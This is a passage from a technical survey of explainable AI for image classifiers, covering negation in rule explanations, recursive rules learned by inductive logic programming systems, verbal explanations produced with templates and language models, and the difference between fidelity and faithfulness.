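The formula is correct that the neuron isn't active on snouts, but one would expect the same if snouts had no influence on it. To find out whether snouts suppress the neuron, one has to insert a snout into an image.

Hesse and colleagues did this for such formulas. For each unit in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The average activations for two networks were:

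| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the unit | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One that activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In VGG19, units whose formulas contained a "not" averaged 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch containing the negated concept. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. Pasting in the negated concept therefore had almost the same effect as pasting in a random patch. A "not" learned from where things occur can describe a neuron accurately even if the negated concept doesn't suppress it, and this may also be true of "not bed" in the bathroom rule.

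The patches with the lowest activation suppressed the units, and the effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer. These counts are less striking because the researchers had selected the patches for low activation, and their definition accepts any group of patterns with a shared effect as a concept, whether or not it has a name. The results show that almost every unit has something that suppresses it, but not that a person could say what it is.

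### When an absence decides the class

The best evidence that a network's classifications can depend on an absence comes from another experiment by Hesse and colleagues, on photographs of skin lesions. In a well-known collection, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. The researchers exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images relied almost entirely on the patch. When they put the patches on the malignant images instead, the network correctly classified 4% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

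A common remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever the heatmap for "benign" highlights the patch. With this penalty, average accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%, but the network still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. For many of these images, "malignant because there is no coloured patch" would have been a fair explanation of the network's output, even though a missing patch is a very bad reason for a diagnosis.

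Hesse and colleagues then also penalised negative relevance on the patch in the heatmap for "malignant". Average accuracy on images without patches rose to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias. However, adding a patch to the malignant images still reduced accuracy from 88% to 43%, so the network continued to rely considerably on the absence of the patch. Their conclusion that the strategy removed the bias therefore seems too optimistic.

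## Recursion: explaining sequences of any length

Schmid's example of recursion is the sentence about a correct Tower of Hanoi, in which each disk is smaller than the one below. In Prolog, two rules, also called clauses, can express this condition for a tower of any height:

```
tower(Disk) :- top(Disk).
tower(Disk) :- on(Upper, Disk), smaller(Upper, Disk), tower(Upper).
```

tower(Disk) means that the stack is correct from Disk upwards. The first clause makes this true of a disk with nothing on it. The second clause makes it true of a disk if the next disk up is smaller and the stack is correct from that next disk upwards. The second clause is recursive because its conditions include tower, and the first is the base case that ends the recursion.

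Suppose a stack has disks of sizes 3, 2 and 1 from the bottom up, named d3, d2 and d1. The proof that it is correct goes like this:

1. The program has to prove tower(d3). The first clause fails because d3 is not the top disk. In the second clause, d2 is on d3 and is smaller, so the program now has to prove tower(d2).
2. The first clause fails again. Since d1 is on d2 and is smaller, the program now has to prove tower(d1).
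3. Nothing is on d1, so the first clause proves tower(d1). This completes the proofs of tower(d2) and tower(d3).

The two clauses are a global explanation, and the proof gives a local one: "This tower is correct because the disk of size 2 is smaller than the disk of size 3 below it, the disk of size 1 is smaller than the disk of size 2 below it, and nothing is on the disk of size 1." For thirty disks, the local explanation would need 29 comparisons, but the two clauses would stay the same. If the sizes were 3, 1 and 2 from the bottom up, the proof would fail at the disk of size 1 because the disk on it is larger, and this would show which pair of disks is wrong.

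### Which examples need recursion

Schmid's sentence can be written recursively, but it doesn't have to be. The word "each" is enough:

∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → smaller(x, y))

In words, whenever one disk is directly on another, the upper disk is smaller. The largest disk in a single stack must therefore be at the bottom. A Prolog program can check the formula by looking for a counterexample, as it does for blowholes. The formula would also accept two correct stacks side by side. Two more conditions, neither of which needs recursion, exclude this case by requiring that exactly one disk rests on no other disk and that no disk has two disks directly on it.

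The iron-age grave is even simpler, because "one stone circle lies within another" needs only one relation between two circles. The description of a row in which every stone is larger than the one before has the same form as the Hanoi formula.

Recursion becomes necessary when a condition depends on following a chain of unknown length. Suppose the recorded facts include only the relation "on", and a rule has to state that block A is somewhere above block B:

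```
above(A, B) :- on(A, B).
above(A, B) :- on(A, C), above(C, B).
```

By a standard result in logic, no first-order formula can define reachability, meaning whether a chain of any length leads from one object to another. Without recursion, a formula can only describe chains up to some fixed length. "There is a block C such that A is on C and C is on B" describes a chain of two steps. Joining two such descriptions at another block gives four steps. Each further level of "there is" doubles the length, so q levels reach 2^q steps.

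No other first-order formula can do fundamentally better. Any such formula can only distinguish blocks by what lies within a fixed distance of them. In a tall enough stack, two blocks A and B can be so far from each other and from both ends that their surroundings within that distance are identical. The formula then gives the same answer to "Is A above B?" and "Is B above A?", so one answer must be wrong.

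A similar argument applies to the statement that a set of objects forms one connected chain. If the links can form any pattern, no single first-order formula can distinguish one chain from a chain plus a separate ring at every size. Counting the bottom disks was enough in the Hanoi example because blocks cannot rest on each other in a ring. Stones can lie in a ring, and if the facts record only which stones are neighbours, no single first-order formula can distinguish one ring from two for every number of stones.

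In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues call recursion strictly necessary for representing infinite concepts such as "ancestor". The definition of an ancestor has the same form as the rule for "above", with "parent" in place of "on". For pictures, however, whether recursion is needed depends on the background knowledge. LIME-Aleph compares the positions of blocks and records "anywhere above" as a separate fact, so its rules can use that relation without recursion.

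### The same condition on a fixed grid

Suppose the disks are horizontal bars in a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each one cell high and between one and eight cells wide. A tower can then have at most eight disks, so eight separate rules, one for each height, can replace the recursive definition. The rule for three disks is:

```
tower(D1) :- on(D2, D1), smaller(D2, D1),
             on(D3, D2), smaller(D3, D2), top(D3).
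```

The eight rules accept exactly the same pictures as the two recursive clauses, so recursion adds no expressive power here. The same is true for any classifier with a fixed image size, since only finitely many arrangements fit into the image. But recursion makes the explanation much shorter. A rule for n disks has 2n literals, counting the head, so the eight rules have 72 literals in total, while the recursive definition has six.

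The shorter form can also help a program learn the rules. Aleph's default limit of four literals allows both recursive clauses, but of the listed rules it allows only those for one and two disks. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system without recursion needs a separate clause for each list length to find the last item of a list. The ancient-graves study had this problem on a small scale, with a separate rule for each place where a growing sequence could start.

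### Has the classifier learned the concept or only the lengths?

A recursive explanation is a stronger claim about a classifier than a list of rules for the heights in the training data, because it also covers taller towers. If the network treats those towers differently, the list may still describe it correctly at the training heights while the recursive rule is wrong.

To test whether the network has learned the concept for towers of any height, a researcher could train it on towers of two to five disks and then show it towers of six to eight. Some of the tall towers should be incorrect, including some whose only mistake is above the fifth disk. Otherwise, a network that checks only the lowest five disks would accept every correct tall tower and seem to have learned the whole concept. A network that rejects all tall towers may have learned that a tower has at most five disks.

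Even a network that passes this test may not use recursion. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it could detect a larger disk on a smaller one anywhere in the image and reject the tower. This corresponds to the formula with "each". The recursive rule would then predict the network's answers correctly without describing how it computes them.

Published tests of this kind seem to be scarce for feed-forward image classifiers, which process an image in a single pass through their layers. The closest evidence comes from Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, who tested whether programs could add up sequences of handwritten digits. The training sequences had two to five digits, and the test sequences had up to 100. Most of the networks they tested were recurrent, meaning that they process a sequence one item at a time and carry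 information forward. The average errors for two of them were:

| Network | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a common recurrent network | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with an added arithmetic module (best variant) | 1.9 | 21.5 | 424.2 |

Random digits average 4.5, so the sum of 100 digits is about 450. An error of 449.8 is no better than answering zero every time. The ordinary LSTM was already poor at five digits, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of length. The network with the arithmetic module provides better evidence, because it did fairly well at five digits and its error grew more than tenfold when the length doubled. These networks calculated sums from separate images of digits, so the results don't show how a feed-forward network would classify a picture of a tall tower.

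### Which systems learn recursive rules

Aleph can learn recursive rules, but only with difficulty. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, attribute this to Aleph learning one clause at a time. The recursive tower clause covers a stack of five disks only if Aleph can already prove that the upper four form a correct tower. Aleph therefore needs examples of the base case as well as of taller towers. If every example has five disks, the recursive clause on its own covers none of them.

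Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced, avoids this problem by testing complete programs. Suppose it tries this one:

```
tower(Disk) :- on(Upper, Disk), smaller(Upper, Disk).
```

This program wrongly accepts the sizes 3, 1 and 2, because it compares only the bottom two disks. Popper then rules out every program that contains this clause, since adding clauses can't make a program reject a tower it already accepts. If a program rejects a correct tower, Popper rules out more specific versions of it. Popper can also exclude recursive programs without a base case. When it reaches the correct pair of clauses, it tests them together, so neither has to work alone.

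Metagol, another ILP system, uses templates that the user supplies. One of these is:

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), P(C, B)

Replacing P with "above" and Q with "on" gives the recursive clause for "above". The template makes the search easier, but the user has to know in advance what form the rule might take.

*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) compared several systems on recursive tasks. Popper solved all of them perfectly. Metagol failed only on deciding whether a number is even. Aleph struggled with that task and with deciding whether an item belongs to a list, but it was the fastest. According to *Learning logic programs through divide, constrain, and conquer* (2021), Aleph also excels at learning many large rules without recursion.

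Aleph could also tolerate errors in the examples, which is an advantage for explaining neural networks. In Cropper and Morel's comparison, Popper and Metagol could not tolerate them. This limitation matters more for photographs than for lists of numbers, because a concept detector that misses one disk breaks the chain of facts that a recursive proof needs.

### Recursive rules from images

Researchers have learned recursive rules from visual data. In *Meta-interpretive learning*, Muggleton, Lin and colleagues (2013) considered how to describe a staircase to a rescue robot. Earlier researchers had used Aleph to learn a definition from the flat surfaces in camera data, part of which required exactly four surfaces. The program Metagol instead learned that a staircase is either a single step or a step followed by a staircase. It also invented a predicate for a step, s1, whose meaning the researchers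 recognised. Metagol received the surfaces and their relations as facts and used no trained classifier.

*Meta-Interpretive Learning from Noisy Images* extends Logical Vision, a system that samples high-contrast points from an image and learns recursive programs that describe it. The original system learned classes such as regular polygons from a few artificial images, and on some of these tasks convolutional networks did little better than chance. The extended version uses a form of Metagol that tolerates errors. A recursive rule can also be supplied as background knowledge instead of being learned. For example, the extended system uses a supplied two-clause definition of the path of light, which allows any number of reflections, to help it tell mountains from craters.

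Dai and Muggleton's system, MetaAbd, learns to recognise the digits and to calculate with them at the same time. Its neural network estimates the probability of each possible reading of an image. A second component proposes programs and works out which readings would make each program give the right answer. If the program adds the digits, the total is 6 and the first two images are probably a 2 and a 3, the third must be a 1, even if the network is unsure. The system compares combinations of a program H and a reading z by the score

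score(H, z) = P(H | B) · P(z | x)

where B is the background knowledge and x is the sequence of images. The first factor favours simple programs, and the second favours readings that the network considers likely. The best readings then serve as labels for training the network further. MetaAbd learned recursive programs for sums, products and sorting, and it predicted the results more accurately than the systems it was compared with. But the program it learns is part of the system that makes the predictions. It doesn't explain a network that somebody trained beforehand.

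More recent work has not closed this gap. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) learns programs that describe how sets of labelled photographs differ, and *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) brings first-order rule learning to images. Both could make rules easier to obtain without a special detector for every kind of object, but neither is primarily a method for explaining an existing classifier. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), experts write the rules, which can require concepts to be present or absent but cannot express relations or recursion.

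Systems like Metagol usually depend on negative examples and background knowledge that an expert has chosen carefully. The algorithm Patsantzis presents in *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* learns from positive and unlabelled examples instead. Negative examples are easy to get for a classifier, because the network can label as many images as needed. Suitable background knowledge is harder to obtain, because it requires finding the objects in the images and the relations between them.

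Published recursive explanations of trained image classifiers are therefore very rare, if there are any. The rules that LIME-Aleph, CoReX and NeSyFOLD produced are not recursive, and neither are those for the Picasso faces. This is partly due to the choice of test images, since Rabold's towers, rows of stones and Picasso faces each have a fixed number of parts. When all the sequences have the same length, a recursive rule cannot classify them better than a rule written for that length.

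## Putting explanations into words with templates and language models

Most people who have to judge an image classification, such as doctors and quality inspectors, cannot read Prolog rules. A program can turn these rules into English using templates, which are phrases with gaps. A programmer writes a template once for each predicate, and the program fills in the gaps for each rule. A language model can also put rules into English, without being limited to fixed phrases. Some methods use language models to explain a classifier without learning any rules.

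### From a rule to a sentence

LIME-Aleph's rule for a green block to the left of a blue one uses three predicates, and each needs a template:

| Condition | Template |
|---|---|
| contains(X, Image) | the image contains X |
| has_color(X, C) | X is C |
| left_of(X, Y) | X is to the left of Y |

Filling the gaps in order gives "The image contains Part1, Part1 is green, the image contains Part2, Part2 is blue, and Part1 is to the left of Part2." This is correct but clumsy. A program can improve it in three steps:

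1. It replaces the variables with descriptions. "The image contains Part1" and "Part1 is green" become "the image contains a green part".
2. It uses "a" when a part first appears and "the" afterwards.
3. It joins the conditions with "and" and links them to the conclusion, using "if" for the general rule and "because" for a single image.

The general rule becomes "An image belongs to the class if it contains a green part and a blue part, and the green part is to the left of the blue part." For a single image, the program can just write "This image belongs to the class because the green part is to the left of the blue part," since "the" implies that both parts are there. If both parts were green, the program would have to add names such as A and B to tell them apart.

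Some conditions make no sense on their own. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, März and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a neural network marks defects in cast metal parts and Aleph's rules determine whether each part is acceptable. One possible pair of conditions is `total_volume(A, B), num_leq(B, tvol_small)`. If each condition had its own template, the result would be something like "A has the total volume B, and B is at most small." B only links the two conditions, so Müller and colleagues word them together, as a statement about the total volume of the defects in A.

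The templates also need to match what the predicates measure. In this system, the network assigns each pixel a certainty that it belongs to a defect, and a defect's "size" is the sum of these values rather than its area. Sizes below 200 count as small and sizes of 900 or more as large. A defect that covers 1,500 pixels with a certainty of 0.5 has a size of 750, which is medium, while one that covers 1,000 pixels with a certainty of 0.95 has a size of 950, which is large. An inspector may therefore see a defect described as "large" that covers less area than one described as "medium".

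### Where English goes wrong

Even a sentence that follows a formula word by word can be ambiguous. "All parts are not damaged" could mean that no part is damaged or that not every part is damaged:

| Damaged parts out of three | ∀x (part(x) → ¬damaged(x)) | ¬∀x (part(x) → damaged(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 or 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | false |

If one part is damaged, the sentence can be true or false depending on how the inspector reads it. A system can avoid this ambiguity by using a separate template for each combination of "all" and "not" instead of assembling the combination from separate words. "No part is damaged" expresses only the formula in the middle column, and "at least one part is undamaged" expresses only the formula in the right column.

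"And" and "or" cause similar trouble. "The image contains a bed and a lamp or a mirror" doesn't make clear whether a mirror is enough without a bed. *HyDI* (2026), which describes a system for classifying molecules, shows how layout can help. Its explanation of a single molecule puts each condition on a separate line, and its translation joins alternative rules with "or". It also labels one condition "not verified", and an explanation of an image could use the same warning for uncertain detections.

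An English translation can also add a condition that the rule lacks. Suppose a rule requires the image to contain A and B, and both to be windows. In Prolog, two variables can stand for the same object, so an image with one window satisfies the rule. The translation that seems natural, "The image contains two windows", adds the requirement of a second window. The problem doesn't arise with "left of", because nothing is to the left of itself. For other cases, Rabold and colleagues mention that LIME-Aleph could use a predicate for "not equal".

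Readers may also take "if" to mean "only if", so when several rules describe a class, a sentence about one of them should make clear that there are others, for example by starting with "One way to belong to the class is".

The wording also depends on which class the rules describe. In the system for metal parts, Aleph's rules can describe a class only by what is present. Müller and colleagues therefore had Aleph learn rules for "defective", since a part is usually defective because it has a certain kind of flaw. Aleph learned three rules, and a part is acceptable if none of them applies. The explanation for an acceptable part therefore has to rule out all three, which "No defect in this part matches any of the three descriptions" does unambiguously.

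### A grammar that works in both directions

HESIP, a hybrid explanation system for image predictions, uses a full grammar instead of separate templates. Salam, Schwitter and Orgun, in *Generating and Modifying Natural Language Explanations*, describe how it turns rules into a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that a program can parse without ambiguity. One of its rules concerns potted plants. With descriptive variable names, and without the conditions that only state that something is an object, it looks like this:

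```
type(Whole, potted_plant):1.0 :-
    type(Pot, pot), type(Plant, plant),
    relation(Pot, Plant, under),
    relation(Whole, Plant, contain),
    relation(Whole, Pot, contain).
```

The number 1.0 is the probability that the conclusion holds if the conditions do. HESIP first puts the conditions into an order that suits an English sentence. It then groups those with the same subject, so that "contains a pot" and "contains a plant" can share a subject, and adds names where a description would be ambiguous. The resulting sentence means that an object is a potted plant if it contains a pot and a plant and the pot is under the plant, though its actual wording is stiffer, with phrases such as "an object of type pot".

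The same grammar can turn the sentence back into a rule. The researchers used this to check the wording by translating a rule into English and back, then testing whether the two rules were equivalent. This check detects lost or altered conditions, but it can't show that readers will take the sentence to mean the original rule. A grammar that always translated "all parts are not damaged" as "no part is damaged" would pass, even if half of readers took the sentence to mean that not all parts are damaged.

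In tests with 1,000 images per task, HESIP's explanations were correct for all images of towers and of green squares to the left of blue ones, and for 99.9% of the images of houses. For photographs of potted plants, 310 of 382 explanations (81.15%) were correct. An explanation counted as correct if its conditions matched the facts about the image, so a correct explanation did not necessarily give the network's reasons for its decision.

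Users can also correct a sentence. If HESIP has learned that the pot is "on" the plant, a user can change the word to "under", and the grammar turns the new sentence into a rule. HESIP then changes the relation in all its positive examples and learns again. This corrected the relation in all 53 cases where HESIP had used a wrong one for a potted plant, which is unsurprising because the program had already written the correction into the examples.

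Editing an explanation doesn't change the neural network. If a user replaced an odd condition that the network relied on with a sensible one, the explanation would become more convincing but less accurate. Editing can also make a sentence inconsistent. A user might change "a green object" to "a pink object" but forget to change "the green object" later in the sentence. The sentence would still be grammatical, so Salam and colleagues suggest that the editor should highlight every phrase that refers to the changed object.

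### Linking words to the picture

When a verbal explanation mentions "another part", a marked picture can show the reader which part it means. Rabold and colleagues illustrate this with LIME-Aleph's rule that a cyan block is on top of another part. They mark the blocks that LIME selected, draw a line between the cyan block and the one below it, and write the relation next to the line. In another illustration, they label three windows of a house A, B and C and state that each is to the left of the next.

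A marked picture can still suggest more than the rule contains. In the tower picture, the reader can see the colour of the block under the cyan one, although LIME-Aleph's rule does not include it. A picture may also satisfy a rule in several ways. If a house has three windows in a row, three different pairs satisfy "one window is to the left of another". A picture that marks only one pair wrongly suggests that this pair was special, so the caption should mention the others.

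The marks must also match the objects in the rule. Müller and colleagues found that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and a similar method did not reliably highlight the defects in their metal parts, so they instead trained a network to locate them, using 86 images with hand-marked defects. This suits their system because the rules make the final decision. But when explaining an existing classifier, a separate detector might mark defects that the classifier ignored.

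### Explanations that answer follow-up questions

Long explanations can be hard to follow even if every sentence is clear. A proof that a tower of thirty disks is correct needs 29 comparisons, and most readers would want to see only a few of them. In *Explanation as a process*, Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) therefore let users ask for details one step at a time.

Their example concerns animals. Aleph learned two rules from 16 examples and a hand-written network of facts. One living being tracks down another if the former is a carnivore and the latter a herbivore, or if the former is a herbivore and the latter a plant. The user can get three levels of explanation:

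- **Global:** What does "tracks down" mean? The program answers with the rules.
- **Local:** Why does Bobby the rabbit track down a dandelion? Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant.
- **Drill-down:** Why is Bobby a herbivore? The program explains the condition with the facts and rules that prove it, for example that Bobby is a rabbit and rabbits are herbivores.

The answers come from a tree that the program stores while it proves the classification. The conclusion is at the top, each statement has its reasons below it, and the word "because" connects a statement to its reasons. The user can keep asking until the program reaches a recorded fact, and can then request a picture. The user can also return to an earlier answer and follow a different branch.

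This example involves no image classifier, and its pictures only illustrate the facts. If the program were explaining a photograph, its last answer would be a detection, such as "this region is a nose", and it could show the region. That would be valuable because concept names are a weak point of verbal explanations, and a user could see at once if the supposed nose was actually an ear.

The tree records only successful proofs, so it cannot show why an example did not meet a rule. Müller and colleagues' program also records which conditions are false, so it can show an inspector why a rule for "defective" did not apply. Absences are still hard to illustrate in either case, because the program has no image region to show for a missing weapon.

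### Sentences that fit the class

Methods that generate free text can start from the image itself, whereas templates need a rule. Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues published an early free-text method in 2016. It generated a sentence from the image's features and the predicted class, and its training rewarded sentences typical of that class, so the description fits both the picture and the label.

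However, a sentence that fits the label need not explain why the classifier chose it. If people usually describe a certain bird by its red eye, the text generator will learn to mention the eye, even if the classifier recognised the bird by the water around it. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, object that such generators have no access to the classifier's decision process. Their own method begins inside the classifier:

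1. Layer-wise relevance propagation selects the ten filters that contributed most to the predicted class.
2. A program called MILAN describes each filter in a short phrase, based on the training images that activate it most strongly.
3. For the image in question, the method divides each filter's response into a grid of three by three cells and notes where it exceeds half of its maximum.
4. The language model GPT-4 receives the class, the phrases and the positions as a structured record and turns them into a short text.

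For a photograph of a lakeside, the text mentions water in the lower half of the image and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. The photograph may not contain any volcanoes, because the phrase describes what usually activates the filter rather than what activated it in this photograph.

The researchers tested the method by having people read each text and pick up to five filters from a list of descriptions, then switching those filters off. The classifier changed its answer in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% when people had read texts from two other methods. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its texts and the list use descriptions from the same program, so readers could match the wording more easily than with the other methods' texts.

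The texts locate things in the image but do not name any relation that mattered to the classification. A reader can infer that the mountains are above the water, but the record does not show whether the classifier depended on this arrangement. A heatmap has the same limitation. The published examples also contain no negation, as expected, since the record lists only the strongest filters in favour of the class and has no place for evidence against it or for something missing.

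### Attributes from a language model

*Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) uses a language model to generate possible reasons for a classification and the classifier's features to select among them. The method first prompts the language model for the attributes of each class, arranged in a tree from general to specific. For a dog, one branch might lead from the head to the ears and then to "floppy". The program then finds or generates 5 to 30 pictures for each attribute and records the features that the classifier computes from them.

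It then matches the classifier's training images to the attributes whose pictures have the most similar features. It removes attributes with few matches from the tree, and the language model adds detail to those with many. After five rounds, the tree can be used to explain how new images are classified. An explanation consists of the branches that lead to the attributes closest to the image.

Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by the average distance between an image's features and the attributes in its explanation, with lower scores being better. For a small vision transformer and a large collection of photographs, their method scored −1.79, compared with −0.63 and −0.33 for two alternatives. But the method chooses attributes because they are close to the image, and, as Yang and Wang acknowledge, refining the tree minimises this distance. The scores therefore show that the method reduces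 the distance as designed, but they are weak evidence about why the classifier made its decisions.

An image can have features similar to those of pictures of an attribute, such as "floppy ears", even if that attribute did not affect the classification. Suppose a classifier computes two features but uses only one to choose the class. The image can be close to the "floppy ears" pictures because of the unused feature. Pictures of floppy ears also tend to show whole dogs, so the similarity may have nothing to do with the ears.

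The trees arrange attributes by how specific they are, and their branches do not express spatial relations. One published example explains the label "nematode", a kind of worm, partly with a negation, "No joint legs". But that phrase came from the language model's general knowledge of worms, and the pictures collected for it probably just show worms. To find out whether the absence of legs mattered to the classifier, someone would have to add legs to the worm in the image and see whether the classification changed.

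### TEXTER

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto introduced TEXTER in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) to separate what the classifier used from everything else in the image. For a picture classified as a cat, an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, gave the explanation "cushions" because cushions took up much of the picture, while TEXTER gave "whisker spots".

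The method uses integrated gradients to select the six units in the network that contributed most to the class. It then creates a concept image, an artificial picture that activates these units as strongly as possible while still resembling a natural image. For vision transformers, this works only with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the features so that few units are active at a time. The transformer ViT assigned 99% of the concept images to the original class with the autoencoder, but only 11% without it.

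To find words for the concept image, TEXTER uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as points in the same space, with matching ones close together. TEXTER translates the classifier's features for the concept image into this space and chooses the three closest phrases from a list of about 130. A language model supplies 100 of these phrases from general knowledge of the class, and a model that takes the image as input supplies the other 30.

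On 100 photographs, TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images slightly better than other phrases. For the network ResNet-50, average similarity was 0.227, compared with 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for random phrases. The test favours TEXTER, which chose its phrases by their similarity to the same concept images, while Text-To-Concept used the original photographs. The small difference from random phrases also calls for caution, because the whole list is about the classes that the network predicted, so even a random phrase is likely to sound like a sensible reason.

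A few phrases loosely express relations. For pictures of bee-eaters, the phrases for two transformers included "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display", which involve two birds. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that transformers use such relational information. This goes further than the evidence, because a phrase can be the closest in the list even if the network recognised no interaction. No published example states where one part lies relative to another, and none contains a negation. A concept image could hardly show a negation, since it depicts what activates the chosen units.

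### Vision-language models and the word "not"

CLIP is a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures together with text. Weaknesses in such a model can distort any explanation that relies on it to choose or write the words. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how well these models handle negation, using NegBench, a collection of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model had to choose the right description of a picture from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the CLIP-type models did little or no better than guessing, and the highest score was 39%.

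On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when it stated what the picture included, but only 3% of the time, far below chance, when it stated what the picture did not include. This is probably because CLIP largely ignores the word "not". For a picture with a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is correct and "This image does not include a dog" is wrong. A model that ignores "not" will choose the wrong sentence because it mentions the dog in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that models often made this mistake.

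Even models with more than seven times as many parameters did no better. In a test with chest X-rays, two medical models lost 15.8% and 33.2% in accuracy when they had to choose whether an image showed a condition or not. Additional training on millions of captions with negation raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%, according to the paper's abstract.

*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes sentences that deny something visible from sentences that correctly mention something absent, and reports that standard CLIP models handle both poorly. Schmid's sentence about the missing weapon does the second. TEXTER uses ViT-B/16, one of the CLIP versions tested. If TEXTER's list contained both "holding a weapon" and "not holding a weapon", CLIP might place the two phrases so close together that the choice between them would be almost arbitrary.

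Models that answer questions in words have had similar problems. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions, and they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs*, a 2026 paper on aerial and satellite images, also cites evidence that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could give false answers when users' arguments contained negation. These results concern models from 2025 or earlier. The rise in accuracy among larger models suggests that the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but that needs testing.

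Spatial relations have also caused problems. In 2023 Amita Kamath, Jack Hessel and Kai-Wei Chang tested 18 vision-language models on pictures whose descriptions differed only in a word such as "on", "under" or "left", and all the models did poorly. One that was almost as good as people at ordinary questions about images scored 56% on this test, compared with 99% for people. Other researchers found around the same time that such models often treat a sentence as a bag of words, largely ignoring word order. "Green left of blue" and "blue left of green" contain the same words, so such a model could reverse the relation that an explanation was meant to add.

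### Letting a language model reword a rule

A sound template turns a rule into a sentence without changing its meaning. The sentence can still be wrong about the classifier if the rule is wrong or a concept has the wrong name. Templates also produce stiff prose, and their vocabulary is limited to the predicates that somebody has supplied. HESIP can use only seven relations, and nobody would have written a template for "whisker spots" in advance.

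Language models write fluently and can name almost anything, but they may add claims that the classifier never used. These additions can be small. For example, a model that changes "the green block is to the left of the blue block" to "the green block is right next to the blue block, on its left" adds the condition that the blocks are close together.

In a hybrid system, a language model could reword a rule that a program has already learned and checked. The best available evidence on how reliable this would be comes from Wojciechowski and colleagues, who asked people to compare GPT-4's texts with the records they were based on. Participants judged 96% of the texts mostly fluent and 82% correct about positions, and found added information in only 8%. However, they found that 44% left something out, and they gave only 58% a positive overall verdict.

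Omissions matter less in those texts than they would in a rule. The researchers had told GPT-4 to summarise, and leaving out two of ten filters only makes the list shorter, whereas a rule that loses a condition covers more images. Without the colour blue, LIME-Aleph's rule would accept any image with a green part to the left of another part. Dropping "not" would be worse, because it would turn "peaceful because not armed" into "peaceful because armed".

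HESIP's method of translating a sentence back into a rule could catch many of these errors. A program would extract the conditions from the language model's text, compare them with the original rule and use the template sentence if they differed. But free text is much harder to parse than controlled English, and a second language model used for parsing could also misread "not" or "left of". A safer option is to let the language model smooth the template sentence without changing the words for relations or the words "not", "all" and "or".

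Some automatic check is probably necessary, because readers may tolerate errors in fluent text. When Wojciechowski and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model Llama 3 70B, annotators found significantly more additions and omissions, but this did not affect their overall verdict on the texts.

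## Testing whether an explanation matches the classifier

A sentence can match its rule word for word and still be wrong about the classifier, because the rule itself may be wrong. The usual check is to run the rule and the classifier on the same images and count how often they give the same answer. This share is the rule's fidelity, which Finzel and colleagues calculate as

fidelity = Σ δ(ŷ(d), e(d)) / |D|

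Here D is the set of images, ŷ(d) is the classifier's output for image d, and e(d) is the rule's output. δ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier puts 50 of 100 images in the class "face", and the rule accepts 48 of those and one of the other 50. The rule and the classifier agree on 48 + 49 = 97 images, so the fidelity is 97%. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a perfect score requires the rule to also reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

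A faithful explanation states what the classifier actually based its decision on, which fidelity does not measure. Suppose a classifier relies on snow, and in a set of pictures every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. "The animal is a wolf" and "there is snow" then have the same fidelity to the classifier, but only the second is faithful. Papers often blur this distinction. Rabold and colleagues call their rules for the Picasso faces faithful to the network, but their evidence shows only fidelity.

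### Scores above 99%

On the 1,998 Picasso test pictures, the rules agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% (8 disagreements), with AlexNet on 99.05% (19) and with ResNeXt-50 on 99.75% (5). Aleph had learned each set of rules from 100 of the same pictures, but leaving these out would hardly change the scores.

A bigger problem is that the networks classified more than 99% of the pictures correctly. A rule that describes the class perfectly would therefore agree with each network on more than 99% of the pictures, however the network worked. Anyone who knew how the researchers made the faces could have written such a rule without running a network.

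Fidelity is more informative when the classifier makes many mistakes. CoReX's fidelity scores with Aleph ranged from 98.6% to 100%. In one experiment, the network misclassified 57 of 400 test photographs of women and men. A rule that followed the correct labels would have agreed with the network on 343 photographs, or 85.75%, while CoReX's rules for "female" reached 99.75%. So these rules captured something about the network that the labels do not contain.

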